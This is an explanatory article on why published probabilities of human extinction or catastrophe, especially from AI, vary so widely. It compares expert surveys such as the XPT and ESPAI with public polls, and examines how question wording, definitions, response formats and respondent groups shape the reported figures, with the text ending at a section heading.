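# Why expectations of catastrophic risk differ so widely between studies and measures

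## What a risk expectation is and how far the reported figures differ

A risk expectation is a person's stated judgment of how likely a harmful future event is, given either as a probability or in words such as "very unlikely". Researchers have collected risk expectations about human extinction since at least 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran a survey on global catastrophic risks. Others have since put similar questions to the general public, AI researchers, forecasters with good records and people who work to prevent the catastrophe in question.

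In one study of human extinction by 2100, the median answer (the middle one when all are ranked by size) was below 1 in 10 million. In another it was 25%, though that figure also covered permanent disempowerment of humanity. The available evidence doesn't settle which figure is closer to the truth. There is more evidence about why they differ, and much of it concerns elicitation, the procedure a researcher uses to get a judgement from a respondent. Elicitation includes the question, any examples given with it, and the response format, which may be a percentage, odds of "1 in N", a step on a verbal scale, a choice from a list, or free text.

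### Giving a probability to something that has never happened

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two common meanings of "probability". A frequentist probability reflects how often something has happened in repeated trials, while a Bayesian or subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes that something will happen. In the Bayesian approach, the person starts from a prior, the belief held before looking at the evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in.

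Human extinction has no past frequency, so a risk expectation about it can only be a degree of belief, which is hard to check. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 500 days, anyone can count the wet days and see whether there were about 50, but extinction can happen at most once. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will bring about a catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out that the usual way to test a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, fails here, since nobody would be left to check the result if extinction happened.

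If the event does not happen, the score is nearly useless for comparing forecasters. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%, another gives it 25%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a probability of 99% and the second 75%, so after more than seventy years, an onlooker who initially trusted them equally should favour the first by only 99 to 75, or about 57% to 43%. If the two forecasts were 1% and 1 in a million, survival would barely move the onlooker from an even split.

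A forecaster's record on other questions is a partial substitute. Researchers select superforecasters for their accuracy on questions that have since resolved, mostly within a year or two. But these records consist largely of events with middling probabilities, and checking whether someone's "1 in a million" forecasts come true as often as they should would require millions of them. Harford suggests forecasting smaller losses that people would be around to observe. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has given figures for extinction from AI, as saying that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate.

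The choice of prior also helps explain why studies differ. In most sciences the prior hardly matters because evidence soon outweighs it, but Beard and colleagues observe that it counts for far more than usual where evidence is sparse. Two people can reason carefully from the same facts about AI or nuclear weapons and still reach very different estimates because they started with very different priors.

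Subjective probabilities can still be criticized. Others can dispute the reasons a respondent gives, and they can check whether the respondent's answers are consistent. For example, it is inconsistent to give extinction a higher probability than "extinction or permanent disempowerment", because the second category includes the first.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and catastrophes that people survive

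Extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all in studies that set the threshold there. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have no control over what happens to them. Other catastrophes kill a great many people but leave the species able to recover.

Authors use these terms differently. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean only extinction from AI. Beard and colleagues use "existential risk" for extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with either. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, uses a third meaning, which does not require any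 deaths. Its respondents gave the probability that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

The effect of the choice of event is easiest to see when the same people estimate the risk of two events at the same time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together superforecasters and domain experts selected for their knowledge of a particular risk. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, some 800 million people. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% probability of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% probability of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A reader who compares one group's figure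 for catastrophe with the other's for extinction could therefore be comparing 20% with 1%, or 9% with 6%, depending on which group is used for which event.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. A separate study of nuclear war by the same institute set the threshold at 10 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study of 272 AI experts, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome. By that standard, the experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. These experts may be no more pessimistic than the XPT's, since financial loss alone can meet their definition.

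In September 2026 a figure of this sort reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that this was his own view, not a company estimate, and he called the risk from present models low. Coverage soon shortened the period he had given. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* had "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, which criticises the figure as unsupported by data, had "by 2030", although ten years from September 2026 run to 2036. Axios' *AI's extinction debate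 breaks containment* describes another source of confusion, which is that people inside a laboratory can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear the odds of a plane crash.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete? (2026)* reports two other figures that individual researchers gave at about the same time. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure is the lowest of the three, but it may be consistent with Irving's, because a steady risk of 10% per decade adds up to more than 50% after about 66 years. How far Williams differs from the other two depends on how likely he thinks it is that there will be no regulation or coordinated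 slowdown.

### The range of published medians

The table below lists nine medians in rough order of size. The public respondents in the XPT's companion survey were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. The AI researchers took part in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts had previously run in 2016 and 2022. The Summit on Existential Security is a meeting of leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety. The Harvard respondents had come to hear a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered before it began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

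| Respondents | Year | Event | Time limit | Response format | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, XPT companion research | published 2023 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | "1 in N" odds, with examples of very unlikely events | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Superforecasters, XPT | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Percentage | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, XPT | 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | Percentage | 1% |
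| Public, XPT companion research | 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | Percentage | 5% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | None | Free number | 5% |
| Domain experts, XPT | 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | Percentage | 6% |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Probability | 25% |
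| People working on long-term AI risk | 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI systems did not do what people intended | None | Probability | 30% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares | 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | Choice of seven ranges | 40–60% |

Gaps of this size are easier to express in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the two rows for the public, the median percentage answer is 5%, or 1 in 20, while published accounts give the median for the odds version as either 1 in 15 million or 1 in 30 million. Dividing 1 in 20 by ten six times gives 1 in 20 million, so on either reading the two medians are about six orders of magnitude apart. The superforecasters' 1% and the domain experts' 6% differ by less than one order of magnitude.

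These distances look quite different on a percentage scale. The gap between 1% and 6% is five points, and the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million is almost the same. Which scale is better depends on the purpose. Every factor of ten matters to someone who wants to multiply a probability by the number of lives at stake, but someone who only wants to know whether to expect the event will treat all probabilities below 1% as roughly the same.

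Medians also hide the disagreement within each group, which is often larger than the difference between groups. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the answers of AI models with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the ESPAI question in the table. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In the XPT, the highest probability a superforecaster gave for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

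### Five things that can differ between two studies

Any two rows of the table can differ in five ways:

- The event and its time limit: a wider event or a later deadline can only raise the probability that a consistent person gives, and many studies set no deadline at all.
- The respondents: someone who has chosen a career in AI safety, or an evening lecture on extinction, was probably more worried than most people beforehand.
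- The response format: a box for a percentage, a line for "1 in N" and a list of ranges each suggest, before the respondent has thought about the matter, what an ordinary answer looks like.
- The date: AI advanced a great deal between 2021 and 2026, and a person may have good reason to change an answer in that time.
- The way in which researchers summarise the answers: the 1,321 AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a journalist could fairly call either one their average.

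In most published comparisons, several of these differ at once. Kestin and Soares adapted a question from the ESPAI, and their audience's mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the AI researchers. They list five possible reasons for the difference: a self-selected audience, a different population, an added instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded, ranges instead of free numbers, and a gap of more than two years. Any of these could have raised the figure, and the data can't show by how much. Comparing the summit's 25% with the superforecasters' 1% has the same problem, because the respondents, the event and the year all differ.

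The XPT rows are easier to interpret. Superforecasters and domain experts answered about the same event and deadline, in the same months and format, so the gap between 1% and 6% has to do with who they were, though the comparison doesn't show which difference between the groups mattered. The two rows for the public are nearly as easy to interpret, because the event and deadline stay fixed while the format changes. But the researchers changed two features together, the odds format and the examples of very unlikely events. It is unclear which change shifted the public's answers, or whether experts' answers would have shifted as much.

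### Other ways of arriving at a figure

Asking people is only one way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They sorted the available methods into ten types and rated each on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

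The arguments at one extreme use almost no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument. In one version, the humans born so far are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all who will ever live, so the number still to come is probably not enormous. Different versions give a less than 2.5% chance that humanity fails to survive another 5,100 years and a 20% chance that it fails to survive this century. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments Very Low on everything except accessibility, but accept that the arguments can help a person choose a prior.

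Four further methods rest on models. Researchers can extrapolate from the historical record or build a simple "toy" model, for instance by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. They can draw a fault tree, which maps how smaller failures combine into a large one, or a Bayesian network, which also handles failures that depend on each other. Or they can adapt a large existing model, such as one built for climate or influenza. Estimates from models can also differ widely, even though they look more objective than opinions. In one example from the review, two groups used the same toy model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, a wider gap than any in the table above.

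The historical record can understate catastrophic risk. An event with a true probability of 0.004 per year has about a two in three chance of not appearing in a century of data, so an analyst who counts past cases will probably put the risk too low. Human records also cannot contain a human extinction, however probable one may have been, which researchers call the anthropic shadow.

The remaining five methods draw on judgement. An individual may state a figure, or a researcher may survey many people and take the median. The researcher can also give more weight to people who do well on test questions. The fourth method, "enhanced solicitation", includes training people in probability beforehand and letting them revise their answers afterwards. One form is the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons between them. The fifth is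 prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, but these have a flaw when the outcome is extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, cannot pay out on its extinction question and asks users to trade in good faith.

Beard and colleagues conclude that no method is uniquely best. They rate each of the ten methods Low or worse on at least one criterion. The three strongest overall are Bayesian networks, adapted large models and enhanced solicitation, and all three are hard for a small group to carry out. The ratings are the informal opinion of three authors in 2020, before the XPT took place, and another team might well have ranked the methods differently. They also complain that people in the field kept citing figures from badly executed studies when sounder ones existed, and this criticism is harder to dismiss.

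Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least in part on subjective judgement, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI, so every published figure for AI risk in the sample depended partly on whom the researchers asked and how they asked them.

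## Polls of the general public

Pollsters have asked ordinary people about human extinction in four main formats. Respondents write a percentage, choose a step on a verbal scale, pick causes from a list, or name causes from memory. The results can look contradictory because some are probabilities and others are shares of respondents. In one US survey, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%. In another, 53% of respondents called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and in a third, 16% put AI among the most likely causes of extinction.

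### Answers in percentages

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, got the 15% median from a survey of US respondents. The most common answer was only about 1%.

The most common answer in a poll can be 1% even when the median is 15%, if many of the low answers fall on the same number and the high answers are spread out. Suppose that 100 people reply. Twenty of them answer 1%, 28 answer 0%, 5% or 10%, six answer 15%, and the other 46 give answers between 20% and 100%. No number other than 1% is chosen by more than a dozen people, so 1% is the most common answer. But when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 15%, which makes 15% the median even though only six people chose it.

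A small study from July 2018 shows the same pattern in real data. In it, 395 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online jobs, typed in the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause. The median was 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500. For the 100-year question, the most common answer was 0%, given by one person in five, while 13% put the chance at 50% or more. Only 4% answered between 0% and 1%. Some people who answered 0% probably rounded down from a very small probability, which a percentage box encourages. Such rounding is relevant to the XPT's public sample, whose median was far lower when people answered in odds than in percentages.

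The 2018 study also tested whether the choice of verb matters. Some participants completed a sentence about the "percent chance that humans will be wiped out in the next 50 years", and others saw "go extinct" instead. Their answers did not differ significantly, so the analysis pooled the two groups. This result gives some support to comparing polls that use different phrases, but the test was weak. With about 200 people per version and answers this spread out, it could easily have missed a four-point difference between the two averages for the 100-year question, where the overall average was only 16%.

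It is also unclear how much such figures reflect opinions that people held before the survey. Participants' median confidence in the 100-year estimate was 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, yet 49 of them volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never think about human extinction. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked two Mechanical Turk samples of more than 200 people each the same question, in identical words. The median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other. Respondents chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%. If about half of a sample chooses options near the bottom of such a list, a slightly different mix of people could move the median by several options.

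The labels on answer options can push estimates up. Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in 2013, and 24% of them rated the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or higher. The lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". Someone who went by the words and thought extinction a slight possibility would therefore have been recorded as giving it a 20% chance.

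### Verbal scales

Two American polls from April 2023 show how much answers in words such as "likely" depend on the deadline and the answer options. Between 7 and 11 April, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens to rate nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI, 44% chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely". On 21 April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults a similar question and adjusted the results to match the national population. Only 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

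YouGov's question set no deadline, so respondents could have had any future date in mind. The deadline has a large effect, since in Rethink Priorities' poll the share more than doubled between ten years and fifty. The answer options also differ, so a person who puts the chance at 10% might choose "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale and "slightly likely" on Rethink Priorities'. The two polls can't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

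These results may not conflict with the 15% median either. If 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years, the median respondent thought it was slightly likely at most. Many people would call a 15% chance by 2100 "slightly likely".

A Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults on 23–27 October 2025 produced a more alarming figure. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would advance beyond human control. But Android Central reported from the same survey that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since the 53% and 61% add up to 114%, at least about 14% of respondents must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, because AI could destroy humanity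 without surpassing human intelligence, but the overlap suggests that some respondents use "somewhat likely" to mean "this could happen" rather than "this will probably happen". The 53% should therefore not be read as the share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity.

Several pollsters returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's "10%" had been in the news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults, which the London firm Public First ran on 13–15 September. In it, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that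 future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Most of the spread between the headline figures of 63%, 73% and 33% seems to come from which answers each headline counted, since American opinion probably did not swing that much within a few weeks. If only the strong answers are counted, 37% told Public First that the risk was significant or almost certain, 38% told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, and 33% told Ipsos that the risk was high. The questions differ enough that the close match may be partly luck, but these three figures are more comparable than the headline figures.

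Questions about concern are also ambiguous, as Rethink Priorities noted in 2023 about an earlier YouGov poll. "Very concerned" can mean that a person thinks the event is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% said only a little or not at all. Quinnipiac University's question is even easier to agree with, because a person who puts the chance at 1% can agree that something "could potentially" threaten survival. The question also covers humans using AI to harm humanity, which was the greater concern for 52% of respondents in the same poll, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

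People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't necessarily treat it as urgent. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but didn't list AI as a top issue. Their belief might be shallow, or they might think politicians can't do anything about it.

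In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that the preceding questions had mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society and humanity". In its second April poll, YouGov removed both mentions, added eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned, so the earlier questions had probably not inflated the first result much.

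The figure has risen since then, though not among conservatives. YouGov reported an increase between March 2025 and the middle of that year, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the split by ideology in September 2026. Concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A change in wording would not easily explain a rise among liberals but not conservatives, so at least part of the increase is probably a real change of opinion.

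### Lists and free recall

People can report more concern about human extinction when a poll names a cause. YouGov first asked its 1,000 respondents about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event likelier than a wider event that includes it. The label fits loosely because the question was about concern, not probability, but the difference is a good reason to be careful with any poll that supplies the causes.

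The opposite approach is free recall, in which people name causes without prompting. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the answers into categories, checked its work by hand, and weighted the results to match the British adult population. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had earlier used a similar method with an end date of 2100 and reported about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

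In 2023 YouGov asked the British public to choose up to three causes from a list. Rethink Priorities reports that 17% chose "robots/AI", almost twice the share who later named it unprompted. By contrast, 38% chose climate change from the list, while 58% later named it unprompted.

The number of answers per person explains most of the rise for climate change. The great majority of Rethink Priorities' respondents filled all three spaces, whereas YouGov's percentages add up to only about two choices per person. Going from two answers each to three raises the average cause's share by half. Raising YouGov's 38% for climate change by half gives 57%, almost exactly what Rethink Priorities found. The same calculation gives about 44% for pandemics and 30% for asteroids, but the free-recall figures were lower, at 37% for pandemics and 25% for all cosmic events.

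AI does not fit this pattern. With three answers per person, its share should have risen from 17% to about 25%, but it fell to 9%. The list therefore affected AI's share more than the drop from 17% to 9% suggests. Nuclear war also fell, from 55% to 42%, but many people had simply written "war", which was counted separately. Together, war and weapons of mass destruction reached 75%.

Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the AI result and calls both speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, and then see from the list that it is an acceptable answer.

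Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll in the United States provides a little evidence on the second explanation. Respondents also estimated the share of Americans who thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, since someone who hides an embarrassing opinion may still report honestly that others hold it. The average estimate was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents gave that answer for themselves. This gap would be expected if some people were hiding their views, but respondents may just have overestimated other people's fears or handled an unfamiliar kind of question badly.

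The rest of the British list gives some support to the first explanation. About as many people chose the death of the bees as chose AI. Few people would be ashamed to mention bees, yet so few did in free recall that Rethink Priorities didn't give them their own category. A list probably increases how often people choose any cause that they find believable but seldom think about. The two polls also differ in year, respondents and deadline, so the comparison isn't a clean test of lists against free recall.

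### Why the share of people who name a risk is not a probability

The table below lists the American results for AI in order of size. Every question is about AI as a threat to human existence, and the results range from 4% to 73%.

| What the percentage counts | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI as the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |
| Named AI among three causes, without a list | Existential Risk Observatory | about 7% |
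| Thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely in 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| Chose AI among up to three causes on a list | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely in 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Called extinction from AI likely (registered voters) | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Saw a high risk of extinction from AI | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% |
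| Called it somewhat or very likely that AI would end humanity | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| Called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First, September 2026 | 63% |
| Were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |

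The 16% is the share of people who chose AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. It is not an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, so it can't be compared with the other survey's median of 15%. The question didn't ask how likely any of the causes was. If everyone in one country thought humanity had a one in a million chance of dying out this century, and everyone in another thought the chance was one in two, the poll would get identical results in both as long as people ranked the causes in the same order.

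YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 US adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025, let respondents select up to three causes that they considered "the most likely to cause human extinction". The shares who chose each cause are not probabilities. The shares for the named causes and "other" add up to 208% because people made about two choices each. If YouGov had allowed five choices, most of the shares would have gone up even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

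The share of respondents who name AI also depends on how they view other risks. In the British survey, people who had voted for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI. Rethink Priorities had no ready explanation, since the party's manifesto had not mentioned the subject. One possibility is that Reform voters mentioned climate change much less often, which left room for another answer. If so, their higher figure for AI reflects their views on climate change. The problem is worse when respondents can choose only one cause. In the 2023 US poll, AI's share would have been 4% whether everyone else ranked it second or last.

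Verbal scales are slightly more informative because respondents rate how likely the event is. If 22% choose "moderately likely" or above, the median answer is below that level. Converting this to a number would require knowing what probability each respondent attaches to the words, which none of these polls measured.

### What the polls agree on

The order of the risks is much more stable than the percentages. YouGov's 2023 British poll and 2025 American poll both rank nuclear war first, followed by climate change, pandemics, asteroids and AI. The percentages in these two polls are also close, at 55% for nuclear war in both countries and, for AI, 17% in Britain and 16% in the United States. In British free recall, climate change was the largest single category, but all forms of war combined came ahead of all environmental causes combined (75% against 65%). Pandemics, cosmic events and AI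 followed in the same order as in the YouGov polls, with natural disasters just above AI. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose one of five causes, nuclear war came first (42%) and climate change second, while AI came last, behind pandemics (8%).

Polls that ask people to rate each cause separately produce broadly similar results. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 70% of respondents said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and far fewer said the same of AI. AI ranked higher on concern, placing fifth of nine causes and ahead of asteroids. This fits the idea that questions about concern measure something besides likelihood.

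This agreement holds across countries, formats and pollsters, so it is unlikely to be a product of any one question. But it may be out of date, because the most recent of these rankings is from August 2025, a year before AI researchers' warnings of extinction were widely covered in the news. The later polls asked about AI without including nuclear war or pandemics for comparison. The other risks in the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll were all harms from AI. According to The Pulse of NH, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, compared with the 33% for extinction.

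The rankings also don't show how much more likely people think one risk is than another. Someone who ranks nuclear war first and AI fifth may think nuclear war is twice as likely to end humanity, or a thousand times as likely. Surveys that collect percentage estimates could in principle measure this difference, but many of the estimates come from people who had never considered the question before a pollster asked it.

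## Surveys of AI researchers and of people who work on AI risk

AI researchers know far more than the public about how AI systems work, so journalists often quote their estimates of the risk of extinction. Most of these estimates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), but few of its respondents have specialised in the dangers of AI. In 2023, only 10.3% said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than humans.

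### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 wave. The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI research venues, five conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The earlier waves had used only two of the conferences. Because the team wrote to every author it could reach, it didn't have to decide for itself who counted as an expert.

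The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views about danger. To test whether payment would increase responses, the team offered $50, or a donation of the same size, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. Many more people replied in the paid group, so the team extended the offer to everyone. By the time the survey closed on 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had answered, 15% of the 18,459 whose addresses worked.

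The survey software gave each person a random subset of the questions and, where a question had several wordings, picked one at random. The groups that saw different wordings should therefore have held similar opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the wording. Comparisons between surveys lack this random assignment, including the comparison between ESPAI and the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares asked an adapted ESPAI question.

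### The extinction questions

Towards the end of the survey, each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction. All three asked what probability the respondent put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differed only in the cause and the deadline. The table gives the 2023 results, with a short name for each question.

| Short name | Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
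|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The general question covers any extinction caused by AI advances, whether because humanity can't control advanced AI or, for instance, because people use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. A consistent person therefore can't give it a lower probability than the loss-of-control question. Yet its median was half that of the loss-of-control question, and its mean was lower too. The 2022 wave had the same two medians, with means of 15.7% for the general question and 20.5% for loss of control.

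The difference between the medians overstates how much the answers differ. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%. It can double from 5% to 10% when the share of people who answer 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. In 2023, that share ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three questions, a difference of about ten percentage points.

The means are more informative here. They differ by 3.2 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time with groups of this size. The gap was wider in 2022, at 4.8 points, but the groups were small enough that chance could have produced it. The effect is probably real, since the difference is in the same direction in both waves.

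If every respondent would have given the general question at least as high a probability as the loss-of-control question, the general question's mean would also have been at least as high, apart from chance. It was lower, so some respondents would probably have given the narrower event the higher probability. Because nobody saw both questions, the data can't show which respondents would have done so, how many there were, or which number was closer to what they believed. Nor can the data show that any particular researcher was inconsistent.

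One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy, which YouGov used to explain a similar pattern in its poll of the public. That explanation fits the researchers better because they were estimating probabilities. Losing control of AI is a specific scenario, which people may find easier to imagine than "future AI advances". Some respondents may also have read the general question more narrowly than the team intended and left out disasters they would blame on human failure, in which case their answers were consistent.

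The mean estimate was about a tenth lower when the question set a deadline of 100 years, a difference small enough to be chance. Either researchers expect nearly all of the risk to fall within the next century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

Respondents also answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

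That mean was well below all three means in the table, even though nearly everyone who answered this question also answered one of the others. One would expect it to be higher, because respondents had to assume that the machines would exist and because "extremely bad" could include outcomes less severe than extinction. The format may be the reason. A person who must divide 100% among five outcomes is reminded to leave room for the other four, while a person asked only about extinction is not.

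The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. An article could therefore report that researchers had become less worried or that little had changed, depending on which question it used. Grace and colleagues emphasise that the median was 5% or 10% on all four questions, but most of these differences do not show up in the medians.

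### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

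On the general extinction question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Much of the doubling therefore again comes from respondents answering in round numbers, and it overstates how much more worried researchers had become on average.

The researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. About a quarter of researchers therefore answered 1% or less and about a quarter answered 25% or more, so even the middle half of the answers covers a 25-fold range. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

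The 2024 figures were 21 months old when they were published, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the events and public warnings of 2026. Portfolio also reports the team's view that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

### How the wording changes forecasts of timing

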